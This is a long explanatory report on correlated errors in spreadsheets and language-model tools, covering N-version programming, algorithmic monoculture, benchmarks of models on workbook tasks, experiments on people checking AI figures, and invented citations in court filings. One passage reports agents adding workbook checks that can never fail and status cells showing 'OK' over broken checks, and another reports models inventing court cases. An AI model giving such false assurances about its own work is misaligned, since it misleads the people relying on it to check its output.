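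Correlation also weakens second checks. Suppose the charity's manager overlooks 10% of wrong totals and its treasurer overlooks 5%. If they miss errors independently, both will overlook only 0.5%. In general:

chance that both miss an error = p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

With r at 0.3, both miss about 2.5% of wrong totals, five times as many. At worst they both miss 5%, when the treasurer overlooks only errors that the manager also overlooked. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to two language models judging the same claim, but it holds for any two checkers. A treasurer who recalculates a total with the same faulty tool may get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation.

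### When clustered errors do more harm

If every wrong figure costs £1,000 regardless of what happens elsewhere, the expected loss is £10,000 a month with or without correlation. Correlation raises the expected loss if losses grow faster than the number of errors. Suppose the offices share an emergency fund that can rescue 30 of them a month. If errors were independent, the fund would almost never run out. If they were correlated, with one bad month in eleven, about 80 offices would go without help in that month, an average of seven a month over time. If the loss grew with the square of the number of errors, this amount of correlation would make the expected loss ten times as large.

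Clustering can also reduce harm, because people are more likely to notice a hundred failures in one week than the same number spread over a year, and one repair may fix them all. But this works only if the failures are easy to see, as they were with Excel's broken paste command but not with its conversion of gene names to dates.

### Separate programmers, the same mistakes

People can make correlated errors without sharing a tool. In Panko's wall experiment, for example, the students worked alone, yet several forgot the second member of the crew.

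Software engineers studied this because of N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely fail on the same input, so the majority answer should be far more reliable than any one program's. Airbus already used a two-program form of this in the A310's wing-flap controls, which disconnected if the programs disagreed.

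Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a million more.

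Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases, a tenth as many. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. About half of all the faults involved at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If spreadsheet checks work like that, the errors that survive them will be more correlated than the errors people first make.

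The experiment used one small program, so the result may not carry over to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately. They had concluded only that engineers shouldn't calculate the method's reliability as if failures were independent, not that the method was useless.

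Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote the program from the same specification in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the main run of a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the faulty programs had made the same geometrical mistake, which appeared in all three languages and with several companies' tools.

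Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, and a majority vote among three failed 131. However, one program caused more than half of the individual failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. The worst group of three failed 419 tests, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### Monoculture in hiring

A monoculture arises when many decision-makers rely on the same tool or on tools that fail in the same way. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even without such a shock, and even if the shared tool is better than what it replaces.

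In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that is available to both firms and more accurate than either recruiter. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

Suppose two firms take turns hiring one applicant each from a pool of three, one of them outstanding and the other two useless. A recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. The algorithm does slightly better, at 53%, 28.5% and 18.5%. If each firm uses its own recruiter, the first firm hires the outstanding applicant 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter, working from a separate list, ranks her above the other remaining applicant 65% of the time. One of the firms therefore hires her in 82.5% of cases.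 If both firms use the algorithm, the second takes the next name on the same list, so one of them hires her only if she is ranked first or second, which happens 81.5% of the time.

Neither firm would gain by going back to its recruiter, though. If one firm alone adopts the algorithm, its chance of hiring her rises from 41.3% to 43.3%. Once both have adopted it, each has a 40.8% chance, slightly lower than when both used recruiters, but a firm that gave it up would fall to 40.3%.

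Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters will have this effect. According to *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), they also found by experiment that it can happen with more than two firms. The theorem doesn't imply that shared tools usually do harm, and a much more accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off. The harm also depends on firms competing for the same person. Two charities adding up their own repair costs aren't competing, so the paradox doesn't apply to them. But they have the same incentive as the firms, because each office chooses a tool for the accuracy of its own work and has no reason to consider whether thousands of others will fail alongside it.

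Using several models may not help if they learned from the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors caused by chance in training from errors caused by gaps in the data. Retraining on the same data can fix the first kind, since another run may get the case right, but it doesn't reliably fix the second. If one case in a thousand is of a certain type, a sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of that type, and a sample of 5,000 has a less than 1% chance. Every model trained on a sample that lacks the type may get it wrong.

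### How similar language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while picking at random among the wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten options and answered by 349 models, two models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company matched more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

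Two offices that both have wrong totals might notice a problem if the totals differ, but not if they match. Kim's measure is therefore relevant to checking. However, it covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often models get the same questions wrong, which is what r measures. The models are also old by now, including Llama 3.1 and 3.2 from 2024.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which models ranked real CVs and each firm interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. But unsuitable applicants ought to get few interviews, so much of that gap could come from models correctly ranking weak applicants low rather than from shared error.

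Another way to express correlation is the effective number of independent sources. Suppose N forecasters, whose errors each have variance v, average their forecasts. The average has a variance of v[1 + (N − 1)r]/N, whereas the average of M independent forecasters has a variance of v/M. The two are equal when:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.70 between copies of one model. Ten copies are therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. As the number of copies grows, this figure approaches 1 / 0.70, so even a thousand copies would be worth only 1.43. In the experiment, it stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the number of copies rose from 5 to 40.

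These "forecasters" were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, betting in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was true. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, so the copies' errors may be more alike than they would be in ordinary work.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) did use real forecasts. He gave 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77. He estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, although the formula above gives 1.2.

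The 0.77 is hard to interpret because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome. If half of the events happened, two people independently choosing random forecasts between 30% and 70% would have an error correlation of about 0.95. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if the earlier researchers measured errors in the same way on similar questions.

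More recent models have also made correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, although the models came from three different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar figure for small models making rough numerical estimates. Those models tended to be wrong on the same items and in the same direction.

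| Source | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 1.4 out of 10 |
| Begin and colleagues | Four different small models | 0.40 | 2.2 out of 10 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 out of 3 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 out of 30 |
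| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 out of 5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 out of 3 |

A higher effective number doesn't make a group more accurate. A majority vote of the five small models in the table was right 70.5% of the time, while a vote of the three advanced ones was right 93.3%. Moving a thousand offices to a better shared tool could therefore reduce the expected number of errors while making a month with a hundred errors more likely.

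Some models seem to differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.90 within a group of models on 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers. That conflicts with the idea that the most accurate models always make the most similar errors.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Begin and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. But when Hossain and colleagues used a related method to train three different open models, the correlation between them fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Both results could be right if this kind of training makes a model more consistent with itself without making it more like other models.

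Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often all the models fail at once. Three models can each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two models' errors. All three will then be wrong one time in eight if their errors are fully independent, one time in four if the number of wrong models is always odd, and never if that number is always even.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted joint failures directly. He tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all of them were wrong on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), though a few of those may be mistakes in the answer key. On 79 science questions, at least one model was always right when there were options to choose from, but all of them failed on the same ten when they had to write their own answers. Requests in a spreadsheet usually don't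 come with options either.

All these correlations are for models answering the same question, but a thousand offices mostly ask for different things. Suppose two offices have a 1% chance of making the same kind of request, and their errors have a correlation of 0.70 when they do and none otherwise. If every kind of request is equally error-prone, the correlation between offices is about 0.007. With a thousand offices, even this small correlation raises the standard deviation from 3 to about 9. With a million offices, the standard deviation would be more than 80 times as large as under independence. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between offices for real office work, and it matters more for diffuse harm than any figure in the table.

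### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Errors can be correlated simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong, but are otherwise unconnected. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, their errors will have a correlation of 0.19, as would those of two unrelated people with the same error rates.

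In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this objection to earlier measurements, including some of their own (Garg had worked on the 2025 comparison of models, and Raghavan on the hiring model). They reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data, adding an estimate of each question's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

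That isn't conclusive either, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model misses a question because they all learned the same falsehood, the calculation treats the question as hard and doesn't count the shared error as excess correlation. The researchers demonstrated this with OpenAI's models. When they included only those models, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared among the same models once they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

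Hossain and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using small open models to estimate how difficult each question was for the advanced ones. Adjusting for this estimate barely changed the average correlation between advanced models' errors, which went from 0.465 to 0.467. On a second set of questions, it fell from 0.42 to 0.38. This is some evidence for shared blind spots. But the small models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the advanced models' errors, so questions that are hard for one group may not be hard for the other. The adjustment may have changed little because it didn't capture which questions are hard for advanced models.

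A bad month does the thousand offices the same harm whatever its cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a flaw, a different model or a person might catch the error, but if the request is hard for everyone, a second opinion will help less. To find out whether embedded models make office errors more correlated than before, researchers would need to compare people's and models' errors on the same spreadsheet tasks, which none of the experiments above did.

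### Whether the errors spread to people

Correlated model errors affect decisions only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for signs that people had done so on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each question, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023.

The crowd had moved somewhat towards the models' forecasts, but this may have been because the models were often right and people were learning more about the events. After Spiro adjusted for the eventual outcome, the remaining movement was 2.3% of the gap between the crowd and the models. For example, if the models' forecast was 20 percentage points higher than the crowd's, the crowd's forecast rose by about half a point. This effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.36), and the data are consistent with anything from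 a slight movement away from the models to a movement towards them of 7.3% of the gap.

If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would detect it only about 23% of the time. Metaculus users also had little reason to copy one of the three models, because their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models' forecasts. A bigger problem is that Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025, and nobody could have consulted GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2023. The result therefore provides very little evidence about whether people copy the models they use now.

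Spiro also compared the kinds of questions on which people and models were overconfident. Before ChatGPT, people and models were already overconfident in similar ways across five topics (a correlation of 0.87), which suggests that models learned some of their biases from people. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with only five topics the change could easily be due to chance.

Even a good study of forecasters would be an imperfect guide to spreadsheets, because someone on Metaculus has to ask a model for a forecast and then decide to submit it. Copilot can put a formula straight into a workbook, so its errors can end up in a budget unless somebody notices and removes them.

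## Tests of language models on office work and of people checking them

A language model's mistake can end up in a budget when the person using the model doesn't notice it. Researchers study how often models make mistakes by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. They study how often people notice the mistakes by running experiments in which people check AI output.

### Seventy questions about workbooks

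In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested whether models can answer the questions people ask about a spreadsheet they have inherited. Professionals in 13 fields wrote 70 requests and supplied a file for each. These files, 58 Excel workbooks and 12 plain-text tables, hold 2.18 million filled cells in all. The models worked as agents, meaning they could run programs, open every sheet and take many steps before answering. They had up to an hour and replied in text, without having to change the file. Another model graded each reply against an expert's list of about 11 criteria, and a reply passed only if it met all of them.

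The researchers ran 20 model configurations five times on each task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.1%, and no other configuration passed more than 25%. The median pass rate was 19.3%.

One request about a schedule of rents asked for a table of "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks", where a break is a clause that lets someone end a lease early. Nine tenancies qualified, six because their discounts were about to end and three only because the tenant could use a break clause. Those three were on a separate sheet called BreakClauses, where a filter hid one of them. A model called Muse Spark 1.3 listed the six with the correct rental values and left out the other three.

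Everything in its table was right, so a manager who checked each line against the workbook would have found no mistake unless she also looked for missing tenancies. On another task, GPT-6 Astra wrongly recommended two products as ready and wrongly stated that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification. Another sheet identified them and showed that only one of the products was cleared.

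Models may get most everyday requests right despite these scores. Each author started from a piece of work on which leading models had already failed, so the benchmark leaves out easy requests. The pass rule is also strict. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria, independently of the others, would pass only 40% of the time.

### Building and changing workbooks

Other benchmarks ask models to change workbooks or build them, and their scores depend heavily on what they count as correct.

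*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 business tasks, which on average involve about 12 sheets and require changes to nearly 600 cells. Except for charts, a task counts as correct only if every cell in the finished workbook matches an expert's version, including the cells that the model should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.9%, the highest of eight models. Its lowest score was 12%, for finding and repairing errors.

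On financial models, Opus 4.6 got about 90% of the necessary cells right but only 34% of the workbooks. Field audits show a similar gap, with errors in a small percentage of cells but in nearly all files. The workbooks given to Opus needed more than 1,100 changes each on average, so almost none would have been fully right if the wrong cells had been spread evenly. The errors must have been concentrated in some of the workbooks, as they were in the Dartmouth audits.

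*Finch* (2025) is a benchmark of 172 finance workflows, many of them taken from Enron's emails and spreadsheets. Human graders could accept a result that differed from the reference solution, as long as it had no critical errors, omissions or unintended changes. GPT 5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of the workflows. It passed 44.3% of those with one or two tasks and 23.5% of those with more. Garre and colleagues report that BlueFin, a similar finance benchmark, has an AI judge grade workbooks against criteria that experts have approved.

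In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had agents build 101 financial models from scratch. The longest would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. To pass, a workbook needed the right answer to every question and could break only a few rules of good practice, such as stating units and keeping typed numbers out of formulas. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's coding tool, had the highest pass rate, at 16%. If only the answers counted, the best agent would have passed 59% of the medium and harder tasks.

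Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) also covers financial models but gives partial credit, and its scores are far higher.

| Benchmark | What counts as correct | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Garre and colleagues | Reply meets every criterion | 38.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| *SpreadsheetBench 2* | Every cell matches, except in chart tasks | 34.9% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| *Finch* | Human grader finds no critical fault | 38.4% (GPT 5.1 Pro) |
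| Poeltl and colleagues | All answers right and few rules broken | 16% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Vals AI | Partial credit | 76.7% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

GPT-6 Astra passed 16% of the tasks in Poeltl's benchmark but scored 71.7% on Vals AI's. A headline about how well AI does spreadsheets therefore means little unless readers know how the work was marked.

Vals AI's results also show how one wrong input can make other numbers wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the checks on whether formulas pointed to the right cells, but only 64% of the checks on the resulting numbers. Many correct formulas used wrong inputs, as in the charity's service charge.

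### How fast the scores are rising

The original SpreadsheetBench has 912 questions from online Excel forums. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent got 45.5% right and Microsoft's Copilot in Excel got 20%. By June 2026 the top score on Ma, Zhang and colleagues' *SpreadsheetBench* leaderboard was 70.5%. A month later Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reported 91.25% for his company's agent. That score is for a verified subset of 400 questions, so it can't be compared directly with the others.

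Vals AI gave the same tasks to successive versions of the same models, and the newer versions scored higher. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, scored 26%. By October 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash had scored 64% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 72%. Progress was slower among the highest-scoring models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69%, Opus 5 74% and Opus 5.5 76%. On GDP.xlsx, Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026.

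An error rate measured a year ago is a poor guide to current tools. The best scores in SpreadsheetBench 2 and Finch already belong to models that newer ones have replaced.

Price also matters, because a company that serves millions of office workers may not use its most expensive model for every request. GPT-6 Luna scored 68.5% on Vals AI's benchmark at 14 cents a task, while the top model scored 76.7% at nearly $16. That is a fairly small loss of quality for about a hundredth of the price.

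### What kinds of mistakes models make

Researchers sort human spreadsheet errors into mechanical errors, logic errors and omissions. Poeltl and colleagues used categories of their own for the attempts in which an agent got an answer wrong, but most of them match one of the human types roughly:

| Main cause | Share | Example | Closest human type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the instructions | 44% | Paid a full month's salary twice a month | Logic |
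| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Compared two profit figures that covered different items | Logic |
| Failed delivery | 15% | Left every answer cell blank | None |
| Built the model wrongly | 11% | Included 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 | Mechanical or logic |
| No sense check | 2% | Let a product's share of customers grow past 100% | Logic |

Logic errors cause most failures, especially in better models. Misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the failures of the Claude and GPT agents, but only 52% of the failures of agents built on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen. The weaker agents were much more likely to fail by building or delivering the workbook badly. As models improve, slips seem to decline before misunderstandings do. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* similarly predicts that AI may reduce small slips but introduce systematic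 errors that recur wherever people reuse the formula.

Omissions matter more when the task is to find information. GDP.xlsx describes four failed attempts, and in each the model missed something that was in the file. These four were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common omissions are. In SpreadsheetBench 2, an automated review of Claude Opus 4.6's failures found that the model had most often inspected the workbook too little or changed the wrong cells. In one case it calculated figures such as book value per share from textbook definitions instead of following the workbook's conventions. Its formulas pointed to the wrong rows, and it got 4.1% of the cells right.

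This mix of errors is hard for checkers to catch, because people seem to find conceptual mistakes harder to spot than typing mistakes, as they did in Aurigemma and Panko's experiment. A model that has misread a request will usually write a tidy formula for the wrong calculation, with nothing in it that looks like a slip.

Agents also made some of the same misreadings. One question in Poeltl's benchmark asked how much cash had moved through a company's share capital in a period. The correct answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents gave the balance, 933.6 million. The 20 agents used only eight models, so some of the seven may have shared a model. Even so, a person who asked a second agent to confirm the first one's answer could easily have got the same wrong number twice.

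Agents often add checks to their workbooks, but these can give a busy manager false reassurance and a reason to stop looking for errors. GPT-6 Astra forecast some figures as the average of the past five years, then added a check that each forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. The check could never fail, because an average always lies in that range. In dozens of workbooks from several agents, an overall status cell at the top of a sheet could show "OK" even though some of the checks it summarized were broken. One such cell counted only the checks that showed "FAIL", so it ignored a check that showed an error value.

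### Many edits to the same document

Most benchmarks test a model on a single task, but office files go through many rounds of changes. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models repeatedly edit text files from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, the best models of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content, and the others did worse.

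Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse and severe, so a document could come through many edits unharmed and then lose something important. The same total damage, built up at a steady rate, would have been about 1.4% per interaction, which is easy to miss. Most people probably don't hand over 20 edits in a row without reading the file, so the result is more relevant to shared documents that many people edit briefly and nobody reads from start to finish.

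### People checking an AI's figures

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment on checking figures from an AI, with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Below each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and the person had to decide whether it was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors.

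People rejected 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They rejected only 31% of the figures that were in the table but broke the rules for which emissions to count, although the rules were on the screen. Each person judged one figure at a time and knew it might be wrong, so office workers who skim a whole sheet would probably catch fewer errors.

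The 31% looks like automation bias but may have another cause. On another table the AI's figure was correct, but people needed to understand a technical distinction to see why, and only 21% got it right. People who trusted the AI would have accepted the figure. Those who got it wrong seem to have struggled with the accounting instead, and probably would have without any AI. Each of these results also appears to rest on a single table.

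Other findings do suggest that trust plays a part. People with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more of the errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall. The researchers measured these attitudes but didn't change them, so the results don't prove that trust causes missed errors. The conditions they did change made little difference. A bonus for the most accurate checkers didn't help, and people who saw three wrong figures in a row at the start were no better at catching later errors. People who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures, but they were no less accurate overall because they also raised fewer false alarms.

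The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of confident wording, because every figure came with the same flat statement that it was correct "according to the AI". To measure that effect, researchers would need to show some people the same wrong answer with a warning.

### People working with a spreadsheet agent

Two smaller studies had people work with AI in a real spreadsheet. In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), participants built spreadsheets with one of two AI tools and did very little testing with either. Evaluators later found formula errors in the output of both tools, and the researchers concluded that participants had relied too much on the AI's formulas. They may be right, but people are also bad at finding errors in their own formulas, as Panko's wall experiment showed.

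Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested whether people catch more errors if they watch an agent work. They built a tool called Pista that pauses after each important step, shows the formula, explains it and lets the user change it. Sixteen people did one task with Pista and a similar task with an ordinary agent, which made all its changes and then summarised them.

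People found an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista, compared with 1.75 with the ordinary agent. They could also explain better what the agent had done. But they completed about the same share of subtasks correctly, 53% with Pista and 50% without it. With 16 people, both numerical differences could easily be due to chance. The study also gives no detection rate, because nobody had planted a known number of errors.

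The researchers conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part while the agent works, not just review the result. Their participants liked working that way and felt more in control. But they also trusted Pista more, and one said they felt less need to be thorough as a result. A tool that makes people more confident without making their spreadsheets more accurate could increase diffuse harm.

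In a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. Relying on self-reports is a serious weakness here, because spreadsheet users are poor judges of their own error rates and may be no better at judging how carefully they check. Less thinking can also be sensible if the tool is reliable and the task is trivial.

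### Whether help from AI reduces errors

Beck and colleagues' study and the studies of TableTalk and Pista had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they can't show whether people do better with these tools than without AI. Other research reports benefits. Sabouri and colleagues cite a study of SQLucid, a tool that explains database queries in plain language and lets people edit the explanation. It helped non-experts complete tasks more accurately. Beck and colleagues also cite evidence that people who review an AI's labels are more accurate than the AI alone, and faster than people who do all the labelling themselves. But they add that the remaining errors tend to be more systematic than those of people who work unaided.

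Panko's wall task allows a rough comparison of models with people. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave a version of it to models from 2025 and earlier. His table lists 16 models that got both bids right and four that didn't, though his text mentions five. By the table's count, 20% of the models were wrong, compared with 38% of Panko's 72 students. The models may have had an advantage, because they could have learned the task from papers published since the 1990s.

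The four wrong models all bid too high, so they didn't repeat the students' most common mistake, forgetting a crew member, which makes a bid too low. For the brick wall, two of the models gave one wrong answer and the other two gave another. Many of the students' wrong bids would also have matched each other.

Even if a model makes fewer errors than a person, the number left in the work also depends on how many errors people catch. Suppose the charity's manager makes 100 mistakes over some years and a colleague catches 60 of them, leaving 40. If Copilot would have made only 50 mistakes on the same work and the manager caught 40% of those, 30 would remain, and the charity would be better off despite the weaker checking. If she caught only 10%, 45 would remain and the charity would be worse off. None of the experiments above measured both how many errors were made and what share people caught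 for the same work.

### The error rate nobody has measured

The evidence lacks an error rate for current models on routine tasks in ordinary use. Benchmarks deliberately leave out most routine tasks, because a test that every model passes can't be used to rank models. The charity manager's request to add up twelve repair costs would be useless in GDP.xlsx, but office workers probably make requests like hers far more often than they ask for a financial model that takes 33 hours to build.

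The benchmarks also don't test the product that most of these workers have. Poeltl and colleagues used Excel add-ins from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that the number of tasks a model passed could vary greatly with the product around it, though the accuracy of its numbers varied less. The only Copilot score among these results, 20% on the original SpreadsheetBench, is for an earlier version. Microsoft's software also selects the model for most Copilot queries, so users may not get the one at the top of a leaderboard.

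To measure the missing rate, researchers could randomly sample the requests people send to an embedded model during a normal week. For each request, they would ask the person what they had wanted, work out the right answer, and record whether the model got it right, whether the person noticed any error, and whether anyone used the result. They would also need a similar sample of work people did without AI. They would have to repeat the study often, because the models change every few months. Companies might refuse to share the files, and people who knew researchers were watching would probably check more carefully than usual.

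No such study seems to exist. If the manager asked Copilot for her total today, it would very probably give her the correct formula, =SUM(B2:B13), but nobody knows whether it would leave out the twelfth building once in a hundred requests or once in a hundred thousand.

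## Language-model errors found in real documents

People have counted language-model errors in finished court filings and scientific papers. Most of these counts are of invented references. A model asked to support a claim sometimes cites a court case or paper that doesn't exist, with plausible names and dates. People in the field call this hallucination.

### Invented cases in court

In March 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the decisions. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the two lawyers at first stood by the decisions and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

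Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had collected 2,334 court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings by November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. His database omits errors that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings are written with AI, so the count can't be converted into an error rate. The same is true of the 111 Canadian decisions that Law360 Canada reports for January 2024 to March 2026, in which courts flagged 211 non-existent cases.

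Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". That seems reasonable, since American courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year, although most never involve a written legal argument.

Vaquill, a legal data company, broke down the 1,492 American cases in the database on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%), and lawyers were involved in 587 (39%). Nobody knows how much each group uses AI, so these figures don't show that lawyers are more careful. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counts eight American cases between January 2025 and July 2026 in which judges made these errors. A judge's error could do more damage than one in a lawyer's brief, because other courts may rely on the decision.

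The database is little help in judging embedded models. It names a tool in only 117 of the lawyers' cases. About half of these involved ChatGPT, and six involved Copilot.

Courts are unusually good at catching invented cases because opposing lawyers gain by discrediting a brief and can check a citation in minutes.

The number of cases Charlotin logs has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 between the start of October and late November. He attributes most of the fall to better models and tools. Part of it may be temporary, because he keeps finding older decisions. He had 712 cases when Ochsner interviewed him in December 2025 for *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, but his latest figures imply 944 from before 2026, too many for the last weeks of that year to explain. On the other hand, more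 lawyers are using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing generally, the number of invented cases per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen faster than the total.

### Why invented references are easy to find

Suppose the charity's manager asks Copilot to draft a grant application for the roof, and the draft includes "Damp housing raises children's asthma admissions by 40% (Harris and Cole, 2019)". If the paper doesn't exist, a program can detect this by searching an index for the title. It doesn't need to interpret the sentence, just as the gene-name scans could find 2-Sep without any information about biology.

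If the cited paper exists but gives a figure of 14% rather than the figure in the draft, a search will find the paper, but somebody has to read it to find the mistake. If the draft wrongly states that a surveyor inspected the roof in March, there is nothing to look up, and only someone who knows about the visit would notice.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) think that real references cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented references, but nobody has a reliable way to count these miscitations. A fall in invented references could therefore be misleading. A model that searches the web may stop inventing papers but still misreport the ones it finds.

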